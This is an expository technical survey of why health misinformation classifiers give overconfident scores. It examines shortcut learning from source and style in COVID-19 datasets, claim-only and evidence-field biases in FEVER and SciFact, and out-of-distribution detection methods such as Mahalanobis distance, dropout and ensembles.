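Temperature scaling is meant for logits that measure the right thing on the wrong scale. In many health datasets, though, the label depends on where a text came from, so a classifier can do well by recognising the source. Its score of 0.99 for the bleach post may accurately estimate how often similar writing came from accounts that the dataset's makers trusted, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not make a claim true or false. If the score comes from shortcuts, rescaling cannot fix it, and a calibration test on more data from the same collection will not reveal the problem.

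### How data collection ties the label to the source

*Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* (Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla, 2021) combines false items from Poynter, a journalism institute that gathers the work of fact-checkers, with true items from news publishers' verified Twitter accounts. Both sets cover February to June 2020 in India, the United States and Europe. But different people wrote them for different purposes, so anything that identifies a publisher's tweet also predicts the label.

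Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, built a similar dataset of 10,700 English posts and articles, usually called CONSTRAINT after the workshop that used it for a competition. The true posts came from 14 official or verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and accepted it if it gave useful information, such as case numbers or government policies. The false posts came from fact-checking sites and social media. True posts average 32 words and false ones 22. The ten most frequent words in the true posts include "cases", "tests", "reported" and "confirmed", while those in the false posts include "Trump", "says" and "video".

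Some texts labelled false are accurate. One example from Patwa and colleagues reads "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19". It comes from a fact-checking site and correctly describes a hoax. A classifier trained on such items learns how fact-checkers write about falsehoods, which may differ from how people spread them.

Links tie the label to the source even more closely. Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Uncertainty based Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection*, counted the websites and account names in CONSTRAINT's training posts. The medical news site Medscape appears 258 times, always in posts labelled "true", and the satirical site The Spoof appears 253 times, always in posts labelled "false". A support vector machine (SVM) still reached an F1 score of 93% after Patwa and colleagues removed the links, so links alone don't explain its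 accuracy.

Datasets that label whole websites, such as ReCOVery, have a related weakness. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports that when labels were shuffled at random among websites, classifiers learned them about as well as the real labels. This suggests that in the usual tests, classifiers mostly recognise which site an article came from.

### How sober prose turns a falsehood into a reliable post

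A small invented naive Bayes classifier, trained on equal numbers of true and false posts, shows how this can produce a score of 0.99. Each word multiplies the odds of "reliable" over "false" by the ratio of its frequency in true posts to its frequency in false ones. Equivalently, it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds.

Someone then posts, "The health ministry reported that diluted bleach cured all confirmed cases." The model treats "cured" and "cures" as one word. "Bleach" never appeared in the training data, so it has no effect. The remaining words are equally common in both kinds of post.

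| Word | Frequency in training | Effect on the odds of "reliable" | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ministry | 5 times as common in true posts | × 5 | +1.61 |
| reported | 4 times as common in true posts | × 4 | +1.39 |
| confirmed | 5 times as common in true posts | × 5 | +1.61 |
| cases | 6 times as common in true posts | × 6 | +1.79 |
| cured | 6 times as common in false posts | ÷ 6 | −1.79 |
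| Total | | 100 to 1 | +4.61 |

Odds of 100 to 1 give a probability of 0.99 for "reliable". The blunt version, "Diluted bleach cures COVID-19", contains only the one suspicious word, so its odds are 1 to 6 and P(false) is 0.86. The medical claim is the same in both posts, but official vocabulary lowers P(false) from 0.86 to 0.01. A neural network combines far more features and accounts for word order, but using the same regularities still lowers its log loss. It could also rate the blunt version as reliable if short, unemotional sentences were typical of its true examples.

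The shortcut doesn't have to make the classifier miscalibrated on familiar data. If every text from a trusted source is labelled "reliable" and every other text "false", then within the dataset

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{text}) = P(\text{trusted source} \mid \text{text})$$

A well-trained classifier estimates the right-hand side. Its estimates will match held-out posts from the same collection, and the fitted temperature will be close to 1. But anyone can imitate a ministry's wording. If one in five texts worded this way is false once the classifier is deployed, the correct probability that such a text is true is 0.80, while the classifier still returns 0.99.

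### Near-perfect scores from word counts

If labels depend heavily on source and wording, a program with no medical knowledge should be able to predict them. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026) provides evidence that this is so. The study compared five small neural networks, an ensemble that averages their probabilities, and three older methods that used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. It tested them on COVID19-FNIR and CONSTRAINT after removing exact duplicates.

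The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all labels with equal weight. A label's F1 score combines precision, the share of texts given that label that were labeled correctly, with recall, the share of texts belonging to that label that received it.

| System | COVID19-FNIR | CONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.997 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 0.996 | 0.927 |
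| Single neural networks | 0.995–0.996 | 0.906–0.917 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.985 | 0.924 |

Almost every method scored close to perfectly on COVID19-FNIR. None had medical knowledge beyond the labelled posts, so the vocabulary alone must nearly determine the label. Sikosana suggests that a likely cause is that the true and false items came from different sources, and warns against treating the scores as evidence of a general ability to detect misinformation.

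That explanation fits the way Saenz and colleagues built the dataset, but Sikosana did not test it directly, for example by training on one collection and testing on the other. Removing exact duplicates also leaves paraphrases in the data. If the same rumour appears in training and test in slightly different words, a classifier can recognise it without any cue from the source.

The SVM's lead on CONSTRAINT is weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Sikosana trained the networks from scratch for two passes through the data, and trained the SVM on the 2,140 validation posts as well, which gave it a third more examples. Pre-trained language models do better on this dataset. Das and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached an accuracy of 97.2%, against 95.8% for Sikosana's SVM. Still, a classifier using simple word counts comes within two points of a large language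 model, so most of the task requires little understanding.

### Tests that reverse a cue

A more direct way to test whether a detector relies on a shortcut is to reverse the shortcut between the training and test data. Wan and colleagues did this with seven detectors on 16 datasets, 14 existing ones and two of their own. They automatically labelled each text by sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the wording. They then re-split the data for each feature. In one split, the false texts are negative and the true texts positive in the training set, and the reverse is true in the test set. A detector will fail on this test set if it judges sentiment, but should still work if it judges content.

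Many did fail. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, reversing sentiment cut the DeBERTa detector's accuracy from 90% to 31%. The comparison detector learned from the same number of texts, chosen at random, so a shortage of data does not explain the gap. The results were milder on two datasets of COVID-19 tweets, AntiVax (about vaccines) and COCO (about conspiracy theories).

| Reversed feature | AntiVax: random split → reversed | Test texts | COCO: random split → reversed | Test texts |
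|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96% → 90% | 51 | 82% → 66% | 50 |
| Style | 100% → 100% | 14 | 50% → 100% | 2 |
| Topic | 100% → 100% | 16 | 84% → 82% | 44 |
| Perplexity | 93% → 87% | 55 | 87% → 46% | 46 |

The detector's performance barely dropped on AntiVax. Each of the two drops amounts to three tweets, and Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs, so such small differences mean little. AntiVax, the dataset most relevant to vaccine claims, is therefore an exception to the general pattern, at least for these four features. The detector may still have relied on something else, such as stock phrases.

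Wan and colleagues found that true and false texts in most of the original datasets have similar distributions of these features, so the re-split created the strong link between the features and the labels. The large drops therefore show that a detector will use such a link when the data contain one, but not that sentiment or style produced the high scores in the ordinary tests.

In a second series of tests, a language model rewrote the texts to change their sentiment, tone or choice of words while keeping the content. Each change appeared with one label in training and the opposite label in the test. The average accuracy of the five trained detectors fell from 77–80% to 6–19%. Guessing would give 50%, so these detectors mostly followed the cue to the wrong label. Detectors trained on texts with altered sentiment also got better at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets, by up to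 27%, without being given sentiment labels. Two language models not trained for the task stayed between 52% and 57%, barely better than guessing but hardly affected by the cues.

In the rewriting tests, calibration error rose for most of the trained detectors, and their confidence went up as their accuracy went down. This happens because training with log loss keeps increasing the size of the logits when a cue fits every training example. In the test the cue is just as clear but indicates the wrong label, so the detector is wrong with high confidence.

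Temperature scaling could not have fixed this overconfidence. The validation texts followed the same pattern as the training texts, so a temperature fitted on them would have left the confidence high. No temperature can lower a two-label classifier's confidence below 0.5, so at 10% accuracy the ECE is at least 0.40.

These conditions are extreme. The cue matched the label in every training example, so training did not favor content over the cue, and real data seldom reverse a cue completely. Training also updated only the small network on top of each detector's frozen language model, which limited what the detector could learn. The size of the collapse is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a working platform, but rising confidence alongside falling accuracy is good evidence for the shortcut explanation.

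### Judging a claim without its evidence

Shortcuts also occur in claim verification. If a classifier can find the right verdict from the claim alone, without the evidence, the dataset has a claim-only bias. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested for this bias in FEVER, a large general dataset of claims that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Each claim is labelled as supported, refuted or not enough information. A BERT classifier that received only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and about 70% for a leading system that also received the evidence.

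General knowledge explains little of this. Another classifier scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, which contain no knowledge. The workers' habits explain more, because they produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were refuted, as were 88% of those containing "failed to".

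Schuster and colleagues then wrote new pairs of claims and evidence in which the wording of either sentence alone could not reveal the label. For example, to the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English, they added a claim that he is American and a version of the evidence altered to support that claim. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each sentence appears once with the label "supported" and once with "refuted". BERT's accuracy was 58% on the newly written pairs, compared with 86% on ordinary FEVER claims with the same two labels.

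Dataset makers can avoid most of this bias. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that also uses tables as evidence, a claim-only classifier reached 58% accuracy, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common label. *AmbiFC* (2021) also reports that verdicts remained hard to predict without evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compares several collections and describes the bias as worse in FEVER, whose claims were invented, than in collections of naturally occurring claims.

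The medical dataset SciFact also passed this test. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked trained writers to turn sentences from research papers into 1,409 claims. An expert negated some of them to obtain refuted claims, taking care to avoid obvious words such as "not". A classifier given only the claims scored 44.5%, against 75.7% with evidence. The most common label covers 41% of the claims in that part of the data, so the wording alone was a very weak guide to the label.

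### The empty evidence field in SciFact

SciFact contained another shortcut, in the evidence instead of the claims. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, examined a version of the data in which the evidence field holds only the sentences that annotators marked as supporting or refuting the claim. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so the field is empty for all 243 of them in the training set and for none of the other 765 training items. A model can identify this label perfectly by checking whether the field is empty.

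Kumar trained four models on SciFact and tested them on HealthVer, a collection of real claims about COVID-19. In HealthVer, "not enough information" means that there is evidence but it is inconclusive. Kumar also trained the same models on 1,008 HealthVer examples, the size of the SciFact training set, and tested them in the other direction. The macro-F1 scores were these:

| Model | Trained on SciFact: tested on SciFact | tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer: tested on HealthVer | tested on SciFact |
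|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

Kumar argues that an ordinary difference between the two domains cannot explain this asymmetry. HealthVer is harder, however, which weakens the argument. It is fairer to compare models on the same test set. On HealthVer, models trained on SciFact score 10 to 31 points below those trained on HealthVer. On SciFact, models trained on HealthVer score 19 to 49 points below those trained on SciFact, although the shortcut inflates the scores of the SciFact-trained models. The 69.3 is also the best of four results, and the others range from 38 to 59.

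The individual predictions are stronger evidence for this view. All four models identified "not enough information" perfectly on SciFact, but BioLinkBERT recognised only one of the 727 HealthVer test items with that label. It labelled 647 of the others "supported" and 79 "refuted". It had never had to judge whether evidence was inconclusive, so it treated the presence of a passage as a reason to give a verdict. This error is dangerous on a health platform, because a doubtful remedy with a loosely related study attached would usually be labelled "supported".

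The flaw comes more from how researchers fed the data to their models than from SciFact itself. For claims without marked evidence, Wadden and colleagues gave their own classifier the most similar sentences from the cited abstract, so the evidence field was not empty.

### Negation errors

Negation matters in health claims because one word separates a dangerous tip from a useful warning. A classifier that relies on shortcuts can give negation too much weight or too little. If negations were associated with the "refuted" label in training, as in FEVER, it will overestimate the probability that true warnings such as "Bleach does not cure COVID-19" are false. If its score depends only on topic words, the warning and the tip get the same score. In the naive Bayes example, both contain "cure" and would get a P(false) of 0.86, as long as "not" is equally common in true and false posts.

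Scientific writing can reverse a meaning in many ways without the word "not", so avoiding that word does not solve the problem. Wadden and colleagues' system misjudged a claim that a certain protein makes tumours less aggressive. The evidence refutes the claim, because tumours grew less when researchers removed the protein. Kumar found a similar mistake with the claim that male prisoners have ten times the self-harm risk of female prisoners. The evidence gives the opposite direction, but Mistral-7B matched the words "ten times" and missed the reversal.

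The ability to recognise refuted claims also transferred poorly between datasets. After learning from all 10,590 HealthVer training examples, BioLinkBERT had an F1 score on SciFact of 78 for supported claims but only 29 for refuted ones. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) points out that SciFact's contradicted claims are negations of original claims, while HealthVer's are claims that people really made. This difference may partly explain the low score on refuted claims, since a model that learns to reject common rumours may not learn to recognise negated sentences.

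### When style and source are good evidence

Defenders of these cues can reply that style and source carry real information. Health agencies are right more often than anonymous accounts, so it is sensible for a reader who knows nothing about virology to consider the source. Das and colleagues make this case for account names and links. In their final system, if more than 88% of the training posts linking to a website had one label, a new post linking to that website got the same label regardless of its text. Adding this rule and related statistics raised the F1 score on CONSTRAINT from 0.983 to 0.989. FakeSpotter, the detector with the risk bands described earlier, also produced fairly well-calibrated scores from features such as emotional language.

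The reply is partly right, because a cue that still holds when the classifier is used improves its probabilities. But the training data reflect how the dataset's makers collected posts as well as how trustworthy the sources are. In CONSTRAINT's training data, five of the six posts that link to the *Guardian* are false. This doesn't mean the newspaper is usually wrong, since people can attach a link to any claim.

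Word cues can be just as specific to one dataset. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) lists the ten most frequent words for each label in CONSTRAINT and in a second set of COVID-19 tweets. "Virus" and "#coronavirus" appear only in the list for false posts in CONSTRAINT, but in both lists in the second set.

Some cues are also easier to fake than others. Someone with a few examples or a language model can imitate the World Health Organization's prose, but they would need access to its verified account to post from it. A platform that wants to use the source would do better to check the account and treat it as separate evidence than to have a text classifier infer the source from tone.

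### Balanced data, debiasing and neutral rewriting

The most thorough remedy is to build a dataset in which true and false claims come from the same sources and are written in the same style. FEVEROUS shows that careful construction can nearly eliminate claim-only bias. But writing matching pairs by hand is slow, and Schuster and colleagues considered it too expensive for a whole training set. Instead, they gave more weight to training examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". After weighting, the share of refuted claims among those with "did not" fell from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected if the three labels were equally common. BERT's accuracy on the hand-written pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%.

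*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports larger gains from a method called product of experts. The researchers train a claim-only model alongside the main one and multiply their probabilities during training:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid \text{claim, evidence}) \times p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid \text{claim})$$

When the claim alone gives away the label, the biased model's prediction is enough to make the product of the two models' predictions correct, so training does little to teach the main model the same cue. After training, only the main model is used. This method raised BERT's accuracy on the balanced FEVER test by 9.8 points. It requires someone to know the shortcut in advance and decide what information the biased model may use. In the study by Wan and colleagues, three general-purpose debiasing detectors had no such guidance, and their accuracy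 fell to between 7% and 17% when texts were rewritten to reverse their sentiment, tone or word choice.

Wan and colleagues propose neutral rewriting instead. A language model paraphrases, summarises or neutralises every text, in training and in use, so that the detector receives fewer cues from style. They report improvements of up to 838%, but the largest start from accuracies below 10%. With the best variant for each cue, the DeBERTa detector rose from 6.7% to 52.5% for tone, from 6.4% to 56.9% for choice of words and from 19.2% to 45.4% for sentiment. It had scored 80.2% on the original data, and guessing gives 50%, so rewriting mostly stopped the detector from being systematically wrong but left it close to chance. In tests where the detector had not learned a strong cue, rewriting lowered its accuracy by one to five points. Rewriting a medical claim may also drop a dose, a condition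 or a "not".

Another result from the same study suggests why removing shortcuts recovers so little accuracy. Wan and colleagues made two datasets by turning questions into plain statements, each with either the right answer or a wrong one. The true and false statements have the same form and differ only in their facts. The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these datasets.

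## The view that the classifier cannot tell when a claim is unfamiliar

A detector trained on posts labelled "reliable" and "false" learns a boundary between the two classes, but not what range of posts its examples cover. If a post about a new remedy lies far from every training example but well to one side of the boundary, the detector will label it with high confidence. On this view, the bleach post scored 0.99 because the detector does not measure how far a post is from its training data. The solution is out-of-distribution detection, which scores how much an input differs from the training data.

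Softmax adds to the problem because it leaves no probability for "neither". The least confident output a two-label detector can produce for an unfamiliar post is 0.5 for each label. It would produce the same output for a familiar kind of post in which the signs of truth and falsehood balance, so a reviewer cannot distinguish the two cases from the probability alone.

### Confidence far from the training data

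Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many neural networks become more confident as inputs move away from their data. The proof covers ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero and pass positive numbers on unchanged. For two labels, it runs as follows:

1. As long as the same units output zero, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function.
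2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward in a straight line, crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one for good.
3. In that region, the lead of "reliable" over "false" is $\alpha\,(v \cdot x) + a$, where $v$ and $a$ are fixed.
4. Unless $v \cdot x$ happens to be exactly zero, the lead grows without limit in one direction or the other, and confidence approaches 1.

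For example, if $v \cdot x$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.1, confidence rises from 0.65 at the original input to 0.994 at ten times its size and 0.99996 at twenty times. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the network reaches the same confidence when the input is about twice as large.

Softmax alone does not cause the problem, because a radial basis function network with softmax avoids it. Each logit in such a network is a sum of bell-shaped terms centred on the training examples. For an input far from all of these examples, every term approaches zero, so the logits become nearly equal and both probabilities approach 0.5.

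Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on images of random noise. A network trained on handwritten digits typically reached 99.9% confidence once they multiplied the noise by 1.5, and three other networks needed factors of 8 to 28. Real but unfamiliar images gave less extreme results. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object averaged 0.95 confidence on new photographs of those objects and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. An average of 0.80 is still far too high, because every label the network could give those pictures was wrong.

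To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues trained the network to give every class equal probability on noise images, after altering each image to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence on the house numbers dropped from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. But confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the familiar ones but show other kinds of object. This suggests that such training may not help with false claims written in ordinary language, which also look much like the training data.

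### Why the proof does not carry over to transformers

The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Text is more restricted still. A transformer reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has a fixed list of numbers, so a sentence can't be scaled up as the proof requires. Transformers also usually rescale their features to a standard size before the final step, which limits how far the top label's score can exceed the others.

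That ceiling can still be high. BERT's usual classifier computes its logits from 768 features, each between −1 and 1. If the weights for the two labels differ by only 0.01 on every feature, one label's logit can exceed the other's by 7.7, which gives a probability of 0.9995. A transformer therefore can't become ever more certain as the proof describes, but it can easily give the bleach post a score of 0.99. Only experiments on text can show how often it is this confident about unfamiliar input.

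### Confident answers to one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, produced strange text by deleting words from normal sentences. At each step they removed a word that had little effect on the network's confidence in its original answer, and they stopped before the answer changed. In one test, a network had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. After they had cut the question to the single word "did", the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

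An average of 2.3 words of each question remained in this task. In a second task, the network predicted whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an average of 1.5 words of the second sentence remained. The network's confidence fell only slightly in both tasks. People did much worse with the shortened text. In the second task, their average accuracy across the three labels fell from 69% to 47%, compared with 33% for guessing.

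The result shows that confidence can stay high after most of the relevant information has gone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary unfamiliar posts, because the procedure searches for deletions that leave confidence intact. The text networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Shortcuts could also explain part of the effect. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can learn to predict many labels in the second task without seeing the first sentence, so a leftover word may have been a cue. Overfitting is a less likely cause, since networks from earlier stages of training behaved similarly.

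Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to spread their probabilities evenly over the labels when given the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall, and the deletion procedure now left an average of 5.0 words of each question instead of 2.3. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement. Like the noise training for images, Feng and colleagues' method reduces confidence on one kind of strange input, and the developer has to supply examples of it.

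### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence. The developer picks a threshold, for instance the value that 95% of familiar posts exceed, and flags any post below it as unfamiliar. This needs no extra computation, but it works only if unfamiliar posts get lower confidence than familiar ones, even if that confidence is still too high. A bleach post with a confidence of 0.99 would exceed almost any threshold and go unflagged.

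Mahalanobis distance measures how far a post lies from the training data in the classifier's own features. The developer runs the training posts through the network, records the features $h$ of each, and computes their average $\mu_c$ for each label $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. For a new post, the squared distance to each label's average is

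$$d_c^2 = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The unfamiliarity score is the smallest of these distances. Dividing by the covariance makes a gap count for more where the training posts vary little. A gap of 4 adds 16 to the squared distance if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 4.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes such distances at several layers of a network and combines them. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance works much better than ordinary straight-line distance on requests to dialogue systems. It also notes that overfitting the classifier can spoil the features on which the distance depends. Most of these methods were developed for images, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) had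 to adapt them for text, partly by training an extra classifier to supply the logits that some of them need.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by making the network's answers vary. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Normally the developer turns it off after training, but here it stays on, and the network judges the same post $N$ times with different units missing. The average $\bar{p}$ of the resulting values of P(false) is the new score, and their variance measures how unstable it is:

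$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

If four runs on the bleach post gave 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60, the average P(false) would rise to 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single run would probably not have shown this doubt.

Das and colleagues used this method in their COVID-19 detector, but only in the small network that combines the outputs of several language models, because adding it inside those models wasn't feasible. When the small network received the average of the language models' predictions, dropout cut the log loss on test posts from 0.095 to 0.068. When it received each model's prediction separately, dropout raised the log loss from 0.154 to 0.225, although the Brier score improved slightly. A few very confident mistakes could explain why only the log loss got worse. The test posts came from the same collection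 as the training posts, so these results don't show whether the variance would rise on a new topic.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, and its score is the average of their probabilities. The networks tend to give similar probabilities for posts like those in the training data, but their probabilities can diverge on other posts, where the data constrain them less. If five networks gave the bleach post probabilities of "reliable" of 0.99, 0.97, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.68. But if the training data contain a strong shortcut, all five are likely to learn it, and they will then agree on the wrong label.

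### How the methods hold up under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared most of these methods, though not Mahalanobis distance, on image, text and advertising data. For text, they used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts in 20 categories. They trained small LSTMs on ten of the categories and tested them on posts from those ten, posts from the other ten, and sentences from a general language collection. An ordinary network was 95.5% accurate on the familiar categories.

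Ensembles of ten networks were the only method whose uncertainty was consistently higher on the other newsgroup categories, and their confidence best predicted which answers were right. Monte Carlo dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than an ordinary network did. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on the other categories.

Dropout in the last layer alone did worse than no dropout, with more confidence in wrong answers, especially on the general sentences. This is a reason to be cautious about the detector built by Das and colleagues, which also applies dropout only after the language models have processed the text. However, the two designs are not identical, and Das and colleagues did not test theirs under distribution shift.

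In the image tests, networks with twice as many filters did not perform better under strong distortion than the originals, so extra capacity alone does not explain the ensembles' success. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, but still require training and running five classifiers. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) aims to reduce the computation for transformers by building the ensemble from pruned parts of the network.

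Ovadia and colleagues also found that uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. In their text test, a post from an unseen newsgroup category fits none of the ten labels, so every answer is wrong and low confidence is always appropriate. But a claim about a new disease is still either true or false, so a health misinformation detector may still label it correctly.

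### Kinds of unfamiliar text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two ways text can be unfamiliar. A background shift changes features unrelated to the label, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, for example when the text belongs to a category missing from the training data.

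They compared two unfamiliarity scores: the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, and the perplexity of a GPT-2 language model trained on the same texts. The AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. These are some of the results:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
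| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its verdict | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs made contradictory with an antonym | 0.55 | 0.05 |

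A classifier's confidence was better than a language model's perplexity at detecting new categories, but perplexity was better at detecting a change of background in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is because a classifier learns to ignore features that don't help it predict the label, while a language model has to predict every word.

A good unfamiliarity score is not always useful. Perplexity separated the business reviews from the film reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier was about equally accurate on both (94.4% and 93.8%, respectively). A platform that withheld every answer on unfamiliar text would have discarded mostly correct answers without any benefit. On the sentence pairs from other genres, however, accuracy fell by 12 points, so a warning would have been useful.

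Both scores did poorly on the edited reviews, in which people had changed as few words as possible to reverse the verdict. On the antonym pairs, perplexity did far worse than chance. The two sentences in each pair are nearly the same, and repeated wording is easy for a language model to predict, so these unusual pairs scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get past such a score.

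### Nine COVID-19 datasets

*Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection* (Suprem and Pu, 2022) provides the most direct evidence for this view in misinformation detection. Suprem and Pu trained transformer classifiers on each of nine COVID-19 datasets of headlines, articles and social media posts, and tested every classifier on all nine. Classifiers built on a version of BERT adapted to pandemic tweets had an average F1 score of 0.86 on the dataset used for training and 0.55 on the others.

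Unfamiliar text is only part of the reason for this drop. One dataset records people's stance on whether the drug hydroxychloroquine works, not whether a post is false. On that dataset and one other, classifiers scored only about 0.55 even when trained on the same dataset. Labels also conflict between datasets. In a map of the classifier's features, true posts from one dataset lie among false posts from another. A better measure of how far a post is from the training data would not resolve this conflict.

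Suprem and Pu then measured how much each unseen dataset overlapped with the training data. They defined overlap as the share of training posts that were closer to a post in the unseen dataset than to any other training post. Fully fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate on datasets with more overlap, as this view predicts.

Their remedy, KMeans-Proxy, looks for the overlapping posts one at a time:

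1. During training, it groups the features of the training posts into several clusters for each label and stores the centre of each cluster.
2. For a new post, it finds the nearest centre and looks up that cluster's label.
3. It rejects the post if the cluster's label differs from the classifier's, or if the post lies more than one standard deviation from the centre.
4. Otherwise, it lets the classifier's label stand.

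Suprem and Pu put the improvement on unseen datasets at 0.1 to 0.2 in F1. The detailed results are more uneven. For a classifier trained on CoAID, the scores changed as follows:

| Unseen dataset | F1 without KMeans-Proxy | F1 with KMeans-Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 articles | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Titles of COVID-19 articles | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Social media rumours | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Headlines (MisCov) | 0.47 | 0.57 |
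| Hydroxychloroquine tweets | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| CONSTRAINT tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Article titles (Kaggle) | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Full articles (Kaggle) | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The average F1 gain is 0.07, and for a classifier trained on the rumours it is 0.10, with changes ranging from −0.05 to +0.36. These gains are hard to interpret because Suprem and Pu do not report how many posts the method rejected. Raising F1 from 0.79 to 0.94 by rejecting a tenth of the posts would be impressive, but rejecting most of them would leave most posts unlabelled. On five of the eight unseen datasets, F1 stayed below 0.6 even after rejection, so the classifier still mislabelled many of the posts that KMeans-Proxy accepted as familiar.

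*MiDAS* (2022), a follow-up, uses several classifiers and measures how smooth each one's feature space is near its training clusters. *Detecting Fake News on Social Media* (Chai, Shi and colleagues, 2024) combines a network that estimates its own uncertainty with the responses of users on the Chinese platform Weibo, giving more weight to users who judge difficult items correctly. This could help with a new topic, but only after people have responded to it.

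*Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with real photographs paired with misleading text. Its detector keeps adjusting to new data while in use, and a filter based on confidence and variance guides the updates. Adjusting to a new topic is more ambitious than refusing to answer, but if the detector is confidently and consistently wrong, such a filter could let its mistakes affect the updates.

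### Familiar words in a false claim

The bleach post is a difficult case for this view because it would lie well inside the training data by most measures of distance. A large collection of pandemic posts would contain "bleach", "cures" and "COVID-19" many times, in both hoaxes and warnings. The post is also short and grammatical, and it has the same form as many other claims about remedies.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark error that shows how distance-based scores handle such inputs. The test treated office memos as an unfamiliar kind of document, but memos were also in the training data. Mahalanobis distance barely separated them from the familiar documents, with an AUROC of 0.56, and another distance-based score rated them as more familiar than the rest. The scores were working properly, since the memos were familiar. A false claim made of well-known words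 would also be scored as familiar. The edited film reviews are a closer parallel, because there, too, a few ordinary words reverse the correct label.

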